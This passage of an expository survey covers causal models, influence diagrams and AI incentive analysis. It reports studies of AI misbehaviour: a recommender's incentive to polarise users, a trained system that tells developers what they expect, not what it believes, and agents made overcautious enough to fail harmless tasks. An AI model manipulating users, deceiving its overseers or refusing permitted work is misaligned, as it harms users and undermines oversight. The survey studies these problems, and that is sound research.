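The analyst can keep both components, permit only one method of changing the total, or replace the total with a better summary. In this example, L − 2H has a definite effect because the risk depends only on it.

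### Feedback

Pain disturbs sleep, and poor sleep makes pain worse. An acyclic graph with one variable for pain and one for sleep cannot include arrows in both directions. Using separate variables for each day removes the cycle, because Monday's pain affects Monday night's sleep, which affects Tuesday's pain. But this requires daily data, and some feedback loops settle faster than anyone can measure them.

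The alternative is a graph with a loop, whose equations all hold at the same time. Suppose a patient's pain score is 3 plus half their sleeplessness score, and their sleeplessness score is half their pain score. The only solution is a pain score of 4 and a sleeplessness score of 2. To model a perfect sleeping pill, we replace the second equation with "sleeplessness is 0", which lowers the pain score to 3.

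Equations without a loop always have exactly one solution, because one can compute the variables in order. A loop removes this guarantee. If pain equals sleeplessness plus 3, and sleeplessness equals pain, no values satisfy both equations. Other loops have several solutions, so the equations do not determine what happens. An intervention can also leave a solvable model with no solution.

D-separation is also a less reliable guide to independence in graphs with loops. Spirtes showed in 1995 that it remains valid for linear loops with independent disturbances but can fail for nonlinear ones. Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij later introduced a stricter test, *σ-separation*, in which a known non-collider closes a path only if the path has an arrow from it to a variable outside its own loop. In 2021 Stephan Bongers and colleagues showed that models with loops keep many convenient properties of acyclic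 models if every part of the model has a unique solution, with σ-separation replacing d-separation.

### Starting from possible worlds

All these repairs begin with a given list of variables. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) begins instead with a finite set of possible worlds. A variable is any way of sorting the worlds into groups, with one group for each value, so even four worlds have fifteen variables. Many of these variables are functions of one another, and d-separation handles such cases badly.

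A *factorisation* is a set of variables, or *factors*, such that each choice of one value per factor picks out exactly one world. Every factor must have at least two values. A set of worlds with a factorisation is a *factored space*. The name comes from a 2024 paper by Garrabrant, Mayer and others, which developed the theory further. The probability distributions on a factored space are the ones in which the factors are independent.

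Take two bits, A and B, and their exclusive-or D, which is 1 when the bits differ. There are four worlds: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Any two of the three variables form a factorisation, because any two determine the third. The only other factorisation has a single factor with four values. Sixteen worlds, as many as the patient's joint configurations, have more than 181 billion factorisations.

The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Suppose A is a bit that someone sends down a noisy line, D records whether the line flips it, and B is the bit that arrives. With A and D as the factors, the histories are:

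| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| A, the bit sent | {A} |
| D, whether the line flips it | {D} |
| B, the bit received | {A, D} |

One variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's, so A and D both come before B.

When something is known, only some worlds remain. The history of a variable given an event E is the smallest set of factors J that meets two conditions:

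1. Within E, the factors in J determine the variable.
2. Any values of the factors in J that occur in E can occur there with any values of the other factors that occur in E.

Two variables are *structurally independent* given a third if, for every value of the third, their histories have no factor in common.

With nothing known, A and D have separate histories, so they are independent. If the received bit is 0, the two remaining worlds are those in which the line left a 0 unchanged or flipped a 1. A alone now fails the second condition, because "sent 0" cannot occur with "flipped". The histories of A and D both grow to {A, D}, so they become dependent, as the causes of a collider do when its value is known.

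The definition also covers the pavement example, with rain and the pipe as factors. If the pavement is dry, only one of the four combinations of rain and pipe is possible, so both histories are empty and the causes are independent. If it is wet, the other three are possible. Together they fail the second condition, so the histories overlap.

### A theorem beyond d-separation

Garrabrant's *fundamental theorem* links these histories to probability. Two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are conditionally independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

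The proof uses the fact that the probability of each event is a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values. If an independence holds in every permitted distribution, the two sides of its equation must be the same polynomial. The way this polynomial splits into a product of simpler ones then shows that the two histories share no factor.

The soundness and completeness of d-separation are a special case. A graph becomes a factored space when each node is given a factor whose values are the node's possible responses to its parents, like a mapping variable. For the patient records, the factors for condition, treatment, recovery and test have 2, 4, 16 and 4 values, which makes 512 worlds. Structural independence between the graph's nodes agrees with d-separation, but it is also defined for variables that are not nodes, such as whether the patient's recovery matched what the test suggested.

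The extra variables can reveal an order in time that a graph search would miss. Suppose the sent bit, A, is 1 in 60% of cases and the line flips 10% of bits, whatever their value. A search that uses only A and the received bit, B, finds them dependent but cannot determine the direction of the arrow between them. Adding D, which records whether the two bits differ, indicates that A comes before B, because the flip rate is 10% for both values of A but about 7% when B is 1 and 14% when B is 0.

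Garrabrant's argument needs only that A and D are structurally independent and that D varies. B and D determine A, so every factor in A's history is in the history of B or D. Because A and D are independent, their histories share no factors, so all of A's history is in B's. By the same reasoning, all of D's history is in B's. Because D varies, its history has at least one factor, which is in B's history but not in A's. A therefore comes before B in every factored space that fits.

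Like faithfulness, the argument assumes that an observed independence comes from the structure and not from a numerical coincidence. If the sent bit were 0 or 1 with equal probability, the flip rate would also be 10% for both values of the received bit. D would then be independent of A and of B, and no factored space could make both independences structural. Garrabrant raises a related case in which all four worlds are equally likely. The three variables are then independent in pairs but not jointly, like the coins and the prize in Shachter's contest, and the theory has no reasonable way to represent this.

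Garrabrant also hopes to use the theory to judge which variables are natural. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1, and independently blue or green. Someone could describe it by its number and by whether it is "bleen", meaning a blue 0 or a green 1. If number and colour are the independent factors, "bleen" has both in its history, so it is the derived concept. But this independence has to be in the data, and the theory gives no reason to prefer colour if all four combinations are equally likely.

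### Infinite spaces and interventions

Garrabrant proved the theorem only for finite sets and expected it to fail for some infinite ones. For example, in an infinite series of independent coin flips, the events "all heads" and "all tails" both depend on every flip, so their histories overlap. But in any permitted distribution at least one of them has probability zero, so they are independent anyway.

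In a version from April 2025, Mayer extends the theorem to infinite families of factors. He fixes a reference distribution, ignores whatever has probability zero under it, and lets the history vary from one outcome to another. With these changes, at least one of the two events in the coin example has an empty history, so their histories no longer overlap. He also uses the theory to find a causal direction in a toy structural causal model. This is still far from a practical search method. In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm could always decide if a given list of independences implies an order in time.

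The theory also lacks an agreed account of intervention. One can change a factor by giving it a new value and leaving the other factors alone, but how to change other variables is ambiguous. For example, if the sent and received bits are both 0, one could make the received bit 1 by changing the sent bit, which leads to world 11, or by making the line flip the bit, which leads to world 01.

Garrabrant calls a variable *counterfactable* if its value determines every factor in its history. For most purposes, a weaker condition is enough, that once the variable is known, the rest of its history is irrelevant to the outcome of interest. If LDL (L) and HDL (H) are separate factors, L − 2H meets this weaker condition for heart disease, but total cholesterol does not.

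In a factored space that comes from a graph, one can reproduce Pearl's intervention by choosing a constant response, such as "treated, whatever the condition". This requires knowing the parents of treatment, but a factored space by itself gives only an order, which corresponds to ancestors in a graph.

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) makes interventions part of a model's definition by including *causal kernels*, which give the probabilities that result from setting any chosen group of variables. Each model combines a factual part and a counterfactual part, and the axioms rule out causal effects between them. Giving a patient the drug in the actual world therefore cannot change what happens in the counterfactual one. Interventions are well defined in these models, but the modeler again has to choose the variables in both parts beforehand.

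## Influence diagrams for several agents and for AI incentives, 2001 to 2026

The influence diagrams so far have modeled one decision-maker or a team with a shared goal. When two decision-makers have different goals, neither can treat the other's choice as a chance event with known probabilities, because each may change plans in response to the other. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2001) handle such cases by assigning each decision and each utility to a particular agent.

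### Splitting a game into smaller ones

In their main example, Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks the view. She first decides whether to poison the tree. Bob cannot see the poisoning, but he sees whether the tree is getting sick and then decides whether to pay for a tree doctor. Alice sees whether the doctor comes and then decides whether to build the patio.

Koller and Milch look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. Searching for all the policies at once is slow, so they ask which policies a person has to know before choosing another. A decision D′ is *strategically relevant* to a decision D if changing the policy at D′ can change the best policy at D. They test for this with d-separation.

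1. Add a new parent to D′, which stands for the policy at D′.
2. Treat D, and everything its owner knows when making it, as known.
3. Look for an active path from the new parent to any of the owner's utilities that D can affect. If there is none, D′ is not relevant to D.

| Decision | Policies to settle first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob calls the doctor | none | Bob sees whether the tree is sick, and poison matters to him only through sickness |
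| Alice builds the patio | Bob's | A doctor's visit is evidence about the tree only for someone who knows when Bob would call one |
| Alice poisons the tree | both of the others | The tree's survival depends on Bob, and the value of a clear view depends on the patio |

In the second row, the visit is a collider because it depends on both Bob's policy and the tree's health. Seeing the visit makes the two dependent, so Alice needs to know Bob's policy even though she can see what he did.

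An analyst can solve the three decisions one at a time, in the order of the table. In other games, two decisions may each be relevant to the other, so the analyst has to solve them together. Koller and Milch group such decisions and work through the groups in order. They prove that the result is an equilibrium of the whole game if every player remembers all their earlier choices and observations.

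They tested the method on a road with plots of land on both sides. The owners build from north to south, and each sees only what stands on the two plots just to the north. The value of a building also depends on what goes up across the road and to the south. Each decision therefore depends strategically on the decisions for the plot opposite and the plot to the south, so the groups are pairs of facing plots.

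With three types of building and three types of land, a game tree for four plots has 3⁸ = 6,561 endpoints. For 34 plots it has 3⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10³². Koller and Milch's program solved the game with 34 plots in about an hour and 21 minutes, and its running time grew only polynomially with the number of plots. The saving depends on the game. If every decision is relevant to every other, the game can't be split into smaller parts. If different choices lead to very different later decisions, a simple diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree.

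### Diagrams for predicting a system's behaviour

Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people make decisions. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind used them to predict what a system trained to maximise some objective would have reason to learn about or change. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues introduced the causal influence diagram for this purpose in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). All arrows in a causal influence diagram, except information arcs, represent direct causal effects.

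Heckerman and Shachter require a diagram to be causal only where a decision can make a difference. They would accept the patient's diagram with the arrow reversed, from test to condition, which gives the right policy. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show in *Agent Incentives* that such a diagram can still give wrong answers about incentives. If a vaccine had made a severe case mild, the test would more often have been negative, and the doctor would more often have withheld treatment. The reversed diagram has no directed path from condition to treatment, so it implies that changing the condition could not affect the treatment.

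A diagram in canonical form can also hide how a decision produces its effect. Suppose a switch controls a lamp that lights a room. An analyst could draw one arrow from the switch to the lamp and another from the switch directly to the room's brightness. The probabilities for each setting of the switch would be right, but the diagram would wrongly show the lamp as having no effect on the brightness.

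The 2019 paper defined incentives by the value of information and the value of control. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that these definitions overstate incentives. Under them, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so, and a pilot would have an incentive to observe the altitude even if the altimeter were broken.

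### Response and control

Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper uses two narrower definitions.

- There is a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, setting the variable from outside would change the decision in at least some circumstances.
- There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on that variable makes a difference to expected utility.

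In symbols, the second definition requires that for some alternative decision d and some observations pa,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}]\neq\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

Here X_d is the value that X would have taken under d, while the effects of the decision that do not go through X stay as they were under the actual decision. A patient who is treated after a positive test has an expected utility of 53.5. If treatment still reduced utility by 12 but the patient recovered only as often as without it, expected utility would be 47.3 − 12 = 35.3. The two figures differ, so the doctor has an instrumental control incentive on recovery.

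This definition combines two worlds, as Pearl's quantities in mediation analysis do, so Richardson and Robins's objection applies to it. But each definition has a test that uses only the graph, so an analyst can check whether such an incentive is possible without calculating the quantity.

| Incentive on X | Graphical criterion |
|---|---|
| Response | a directed path from X to the decision, after removing non-requisite information arcs |
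| Instrumental control | a directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

In the patient's diagram, a path runs from condition to test to treatment, so the graph allows response incentives on the condition and the test. Another path runs from treatment through recovery to the utility, so the graph also allows a control incentive on recovery. It allows no control incentive on the condition because treatment cannot change the condition on admission, even though a doctor without a test would gain 17 points if every patient's condition were mild.

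The proof of each criterion shows that no choice of probabilities and utilities can create the incentive if the path is missing, and that at least one choice does if the path is present. The proofs concern optimal policies, take the causal graph as given, and assume a single decision, finitely many values for each variable, and independent disturbances.

A graphical criterion can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists. For example, the doctor has a response incentive on the test when treatment costs 12 but not when it costs 10, although the graph is the same. Even when there is an incentive, a trained system may not have found an optimal policy, so experiments on that system are needed to determine whether it acts on the incentive.

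Designers may want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, but not want a university's grade predictor to have one on an applicant's race. In Everitt and colleagues' example, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects later grades. The predictor is given the school and the student's gender, which does not affect grades. The graph allows a response incentive on race, through the school, but none on gender. Hiding the school from the predictor removes that path, although the predictor would then use race if given access to it.

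### A recommender and its users' opinions

Everitt and colleagues' other main example is a system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. It has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts it shows can affect the user's later opinions, and both the posts and the later opinions affect clicks. The path

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive on opinions, so the system might gain clicks by changing what users think.

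Whether it would depends on the numbers. Suppose polarising posts always polarise a user, calm posts leave the user calm, and clicks per hundred posts are as follows.

| Posts shown | Calm user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 4 |
| Polarising | 12 | 30 |

Polarising posts get 30 clicks and calm ones get 10, so the best policy is to show polarising posts. If those posts had left the user calm, they would have got only 12 clicks. The system gains the other 18 by changing the user's opinions, so it has a control incentive on those opinions.

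If the 30 were 8 instead, calm posts would be the better choice, with 10 clicks against 8. There would still be a control incentive on opinions, because calm posts would get only 4 clicks from a polarised user, but the incentive would be to keep the user calm. If opinions made no difference to clicks, there would be no control incentive, though the same graph fits all three cases.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. The user's later opinions then have no path to the reward, so the system no longer has a control incentive on them. The prediction must be about the original user, because a model trained on clicks from users whose opinions had already shifted would bring the effect of the shift back into the reward. One remedy is to predict how many clicks each post would get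 if the user saw it on its own.

Removing the incentive does not always remove the harm. With the original numbers, the model, which predicts clicks for a calm user, would give 12 for polarising posts and 10 for calm ones. The redesigned system would therefore still show polarising posts, and users would still become polarised. This would be a side effect, which the definition of the incentive deliberately excludes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separately defines intention, which concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. Intention has the same graphical criteria as a control incentive, so the graph alone cannot distinguish the two.

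### Arrows between policies

Predicting the effect of a new rule or technology often requires knowing whether people will adjust to it. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) combine Koller and Milch's diagrams with causal arrows and call the result a *causal game*. They also give every variable an extra parent for its policy or probability table, as MacDermott and colleagues did for Newcomb's problem. Arrows between the extra parents show what each policy depends on.

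Their example is a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. Going reduces a hard worker's utility by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, while getting a job adds 5 for either. A firm decides whether to hire the worker, seeing only whether they have a degree. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

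Suppose only 20% of workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm rejects everyone, which gives the firm an average payoff of −0.2. Hiring everyone would give it 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. Now a training scheme makes every worker hard-working. If the firm has already fixed its hiring policy, it continues to reject everyone and its payoff falls to −1. If it learns of the scheme before choosing a policy, it hires everyone and gets 3.

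Hammond and colleagues call these *post-policy* and *pre-policy* interventions. A post-policy intervention changes the workers but not the firm's policy, while a pre-policy intervention also acts through an arrow from the proportion of hard workers to the firm's policy. An analyst who drew only the ordinary variables could not distinguish the two.

The arrows between policies can form a loop. The worker's best policy depends on whom the firm hires, while the firm's best policy depends on who goes to university, since that determines what the firm can infer from an applicant's degree. Like other feedback loops, this one may have several solutions, which here are the equilibria. Hammond and colleagues therefore pose causal questions about all the equilibria at once, such as whether an intervention would raise someone's payoff in every Nash equilibrium. Answering these questions requires the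 usual causal assumptions and a further one about how the players choose.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the causal models for a single agent by letting earlier variables limit which options are available, so an analyst no longer needs a huge penalty to exclude an impossible choice. They also allow inputs with no equation or probabilities, so one model can supply another's inputs.

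They illustrate this with a consumer who divides money between two periods. Savings are the only link between the periods, so an analyst can solve the second period for every level of savings and then use the result to solve the first. Suppose the consumer has 90 to spend, no later income or interest, and a utility in each period equal to the logarithm of spending, with the second period counting half as much. The best plan is to spend 60 now and 30 later.

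A *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time, with a variable for how much the future counts. In the standard model of an agent with partial information, the partially observable Markov decision process, the agent updates its beliefs rationally. Benthall and Lujan drop this assumption, so their models can include an agent that chooses what to remember when remembering uses resources. The framework does not yet cover several agents.

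### An experimental test for agency

All these diagrams start from someone's judgement about which variables are decisions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for a way to test this by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

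They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and give the mouse time to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left.

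Two further experiments identify the decision and the goal.

- The experimenters make the mouse's choice ineffective, so that it no longer affects where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the location of the cheese, it had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve. The choice is a decision.
- They make finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

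Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The main ones are that agents respond optimally to every change, that they break ties in a fixed way, and that experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. These conditions are hard to meet for a large AI system, which may need retraining after each change. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

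Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour. They count the training process as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

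They count people as agents partly because one can tell a person about a change. A language model with fixed weights can also change its plan when a prompt describes new circumstances. Whether it passes the test depends on whether one treats the prompt as informing the model of a change in the world or as another input to an unchanged policy.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such choices cannot be avoided. They mainly criticise a later measure by MacDermott and others, which scores how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises a given utility. If the maze contains no cheese, every policy is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. MacDermott and others had already proved that their measure is zero for any utility the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that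 what counts as affecting a utility depends on how one builds the model.

They accept that another proposal, by Everitt and others, could help distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. The method is to estimate a system's abilities in controlled tasks, then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. This does not address their objection about detail. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can offer bread to tell the last two apart, but only after thinking to include bread in the model.

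Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They have shown that the answer depends on which variables and possible goals are listed, as Halpern and Pearl accept for actual causes. This does not show that the answer is arbitrary, since two researchers who agree on the list and the experiments should get the same result. Their worry about systems with several agents also depends on the case. Koller and Milch's method cannot split up two mice racing for one piece of cheese, but it can split 34 landowners into 17 small groups.

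### Language models that draw their own diagrams

A causal influence diagram might also help an AI system during a task. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw one before starting. The model lists the relevant circumstances, its available actions and its objectives, and connects them with arrows. It then acts with a text version of the diagram in its prompt, and may revise the diagram after each step.

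The experiments tested four models from 2024 on three sets of tasks. The largest set has 4,050 cases of harmful code, such as scripts that delete sensitive files. The baselines were a basic prompt and a prompt that told the model to put safety first and look for risks.

| Model | Refused: basic prompt | Refused: safety prompt | Refused: diagram | Harm succeeded: safety prompt | Harm succeeded: diagram |
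|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% | 60% | 52% |

On risky mobile phone tasks, the diagram raised GPT-4o's refusal rate by 54 percentage points compared with a safety prompt. It also reduced success on harmless tasks by up to 14%, mainly because the models requested permission before reading text messages. The gain over safety prompts was smaller on the third set of tasks, which included openly harmful requests.

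These results show that the whole procedure made the models more cautious, but not how much of the gain came from causal reasoning, because the instructions also told the models to think about how to act more safely. The software checked each diagram for faults such as cycles and disconnected parts, but it could not check whether the arrows were correct. A model that overlooked a danger when drawing the diagram could also miss it when acting.

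### Honest answers about hidden facts

An AI system may know things that its developers cannot check. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* is how to train the system to report what it believes about those things. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to prove a limit on how far training can guarantee such reports.

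Their example is a system that reads weather reports and answers questions. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody records it. The developers can base the reward only on what they observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

Suppose the developers judge answers about sunshine from the measurements, and their judgements are correct throughout training. An honest system reports whether it believes the sun was shining. Another system gives whichever answer it predicts the developers would mark as correct. Both get full marks. After training, a sprinkler wets the rain gauge on a sunny day, and both systems can tell from the pattern of readings that the water was not rain. The honest system answers that it was sunny, while the other answers that it was overcast, because the developers would think so.

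The theorem is that a training strategy may produce the second kind of system if it has no way to prefer one *robustly capable* agent to another, even when all the feedback in training is correct. A robustly capable agent adopts an optimal policy after any change in the probabilities of its environment. As with the two hospitals whose records were identical, more data of the same kind would not distinguish the honest system from the other.

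Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, and assume that the system uses that model optimally. Real systems may not have such well-ordered beliefs. The theorem also shows only that the training strategies it covers cannot guarantee an honest system. It does not give the probability that training will produce a dishonest one, and a strategy might usually produce an honest system because honesty is easier to learn. It also does not cover strategies that select systems by their internal workings as well as their answers, so the paper's title is broader than its theorem.

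## Recovering causal beliefs from choices, 2016 to 2026

An observer who cannot rely on an agent's reports about the world can look at its choices instead. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, an observer can work out from them how probable the person thinks each state is and how much they value each consequence. Economists and computer scientists have since asked whether an observer can recover a causal graph in the same way.

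A single choice is not enough to identify a person's causal beliefs. Suppose a doctor in the first hospital has no test and treats no one. She may wrongly believe that the drug makes patients' conditions worse, as it does in the second hospital. Or she may know that the drug raises the recovery rate by 15 points, but count its side effects as a loss of 20 points instead of 12. The observer needs to see more of her choices to tell which explanation is right.

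### Betting after an intervention

Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, adds a step to Savage's scheme. The decision-maker first sets some of the variables, or none, to values of her choice. She then bets on the remaining variables, and her bets reveal her probabilities after that intervention. One variable causes another if setting the first changes her bets on the second while she holds all the others fixed by intervention.

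Suppose a risk-neutral person believes the patient table and can buy a bet that pays $100 if the patient recovers. She fixes the test result and sets the treatment to "treated". The bet is worth $60 to her if she makes the condition severe and $90 if she makes it mild, so she regards the condition as a cause of recovery. If she fixes the condition and the treatment instead, forcing the test to read positive or negative does not change the bet's value to her, so she does not regard the test as a cause of recovery.

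Schenone assumes that she maximises expected utility after every intervention, gives every joint configuration some probability, and has left no common cause out of the model. Three axioms connect her causes to her probabilities:

1. In any group of variables, at least one has no cause within the group, so causes never run in a circle.
2. If she observes or sets some of a variable's causes, the remaining causes still give her information about it.
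3. If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once she knows the causes of both.

The 2020 version of the paper extends the third axiom to cases where the decision maker also knows the values of any other variables. This is too strong. For example, rain and a broken pipe become dependent once she learns that the pavement is wet. The axiom needs an exception for observations that open a path between the two variables.

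The main theorem is that these axioms hold exactly when an acyclic graph with arrows from cause to effect represents her probabilities after every intervention. That graph is unique. The two hospitals' graphs fit the same records, but someone who sets the treatment and then bets on the condition will change her bets only if she believes the second graph.

The graph justifies calculating the effects of interventions from records only if she also satisfies a fourth axiom. Under this axiom, her bets on a variable must be the same whether she observed its causes or set them. Suppose she expects recovery rates to be 5 percentage points higher in any experiment because staff watch the patients more closely. She can still satisfy the first three axioms with the usual graph for the first hospital, but she expects 80% of patients to recover if a researcher treats them all, while the adjustment formula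 gives 75%. Schenone concludes that Pearl's interventional probabilities require an assumption beyond the causal graph.

Schenone offers these axioms as standards for a researcher's statistical model, not as a description of how people behave. Collecting the bets from real people would be hard because some bets require making a patient severely ill.

### Reading a causal model from indifference

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, infer causal beliefs from how a decision-maker ranks interventions whose results she cares about, without the separate bets. These include conditional interventions such as "if the condition is severe, treat". Suppose that, in some fully described situation, she is indifferent between treating the patient and treating the patient while also intervening directly to guarantee recovery. She then seems to believe that treatment alone would lead to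 recovery in that situation.

One axiom, which Halpern and Piermont take from earlier work, makes the decision maker's preferences consistent enough for an expected-utility calculation. The others concern causes. Every intervention must have a definite result, setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing else, and causes must not run in a circle. The background circumstances must also determine the value of every other variable. From preferences that satisfy these axioms, the observer can construct a structural causal model, probabilities for the background circumstances, and a utility for each outcome.

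The model may not be unique, because the decision-maker may be indifferent to changes in a variable she does not care about. A doctor who cares only about recovery and side effects does not mind whether a wizard also forges the test result, so her preferences do not reveal what she thinks causes that result. Schenone's bets avoid this problem by attaching money to every variable.

Conditional interventions can also refer to background variables that nobody can observe. If the mapping variable R(T) is one of them, the doctor can rank the policy "treat only the patients who would recover if treated but not otherwise". She would value this policy much more if she believes the drug is double-edged than if she believes it is harmless, so her ranking could reveal a counterfactual belief that no trial can test. But nobody could carry out the policy, so the observer would have to ask her about an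 imaginary choice.

Halpern and Piermont contrast their theory with Schenone's and with a 2021 theory by the economists Andrew Ellis and Heidi Thysen. They describe both as statistical approaches that define causation by a lack of conditional independence, whereas structural equations give more detail about the mechanisms. This description fits Schenone's theory only loosely, because its definition of causation also requires the decision-maker to intervene.

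In Halpern and Piermont's theory, the decision-maker is certain of the equations and uncertain only about the background. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (Gonzalez Soto, Danks and colleagues, 2019) extends the rule of maximising expected utility to a decision-maker who does not know the causal mechanism.

### Correct data and a wrong graph

People can satisfy all these axioms and still be wrong about causes. In a review of the subject, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, credit the economist Ran Spiegler with introducing causal graphs to economics in 2016. Spiegler studies people who know the correct frequencies but combine them using a wrong graph:

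$$\tilde P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{believed parents of } x_i)$$

Every factor on the right is a true frequency. If the graph is wrong, however, their product may differ from the true distribution.

Suppose half the population has an illness that raises a marker in the blood. A pill keeps the marker normal but does nothing for the illness, and people decide whether to take it without knowing if they are ill. The true graph is

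pill → marker ← illness

but people believe

pill → marker → illness

They see correctly that everyone who takes the pill has a normal marker, compared with half of those who do not, and that people with a normal marker are healthier. But they combine these facts using the wrong graph, so they conclude that the pill protects them.

| Share who take the pill | Believed chance of health with the pill | Believed chance without it | Apparent benefit |
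|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| half | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| two thirds | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| almost all | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

The apparent benefit shrinks as more people take the pill, because more of those with a normal marker are then ill. If people consider the pill's price and side effects as bad as losing 30 points in the chance of health, they have reason to start taking it when few others do and to stop when nearly everyone does. The share of people taking it settles at two thirds, although the pill is useless. More data would not change their minds if they kept combining it the same way, because every frequency they use is correct. They could find the mistake by comparing people who take the pill with people who do not, since half of each group is healthy.

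Experiments show that people use causal structure when they reason. Ambuehl and colleagues report that people explain away one cause when they learn of another, and that they distinguish intervening from observing. When participants judge how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, they often neglect how rare the cancer is. In a 2007 study, Krynski and Tenenbaum found that participants made this mistake less often when told that benign cysts can cause false positives.

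Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but studies that ran for days or weeks have often found the same general patterns. There is less evidence that people make the kind of mistake described in the pill example. Ambuehl and colleagues note that economists' work on wrong causal models has been largely theoretical, while cognitive scientists have concentrated on how people learn the true structure. The pill example therefore shows what would happen if people reasoned this way, but not how common that is.

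### Agents that adapt to every intervention

An observer may also learn about an agent's causal beliefs from how well it performs. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it has low *regret* under a wide enough range of interventions. Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible.

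The setting is a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility, in which the decision does not affect any chance variable that affects the utility. The patient's diagram does not meet this requirement, because treatment affects recovery. Averaging over recovery, as in the first step of solving the diagram, gives a version that does. Treatment then gains 8 points in a severe case and loses 2 in a mild one, so the doctor should treat when the probability of a severe condition is above 0.2.

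The interventions fix a variable at some value or change its value by a rule that ignores all the other variables. They also include lotteries over such changes. The agent knows which lottery applies but cannot practise under the new conditions.

The proof finds the lotteries at which the best decision switches. Suppose a doctor with no test hears that, with probability q, someone has already made the patient's condition mild. The probability of a severe condition is then 0.5(1 − q), so she should stop treating when q reaches 0.6 and this probability falls to 0.2. An observer who knows her utilities and sees her switch at 0.6 can calculate that her original probability was 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

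The switch can also reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose the intervention comes before the test, and the test is positive. Without any intervention, treating the patients who test positive adds 3.4 points to the average utility of all patients. If someone has made every condition mild, treatment costs 2 points for each patient who tests positive. When the condition causes the test result, only 20% of these patients test positive, and the gain from treating is

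$$3.4(1-q)-0.4q$$

If the test result caused the condition instead, 55% would still test positive, and the gain would be

$$3.4(1-q)-1.1q$$

The doctor should stop treating at q ≈ 0.89 in the first case and q ≈ 0.76 in the second. The direction of this arrow made no difference to the best policy in a hospital where nobody intervened on the condition, but a doctor who has to adapt to such interventions needs to know the correct direction.

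The general theorem is that, for almost all diagrams of this kind, the best decisions under all these lotteries determine the graph and probabilities of every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions require particular parameter values, such as those for which a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

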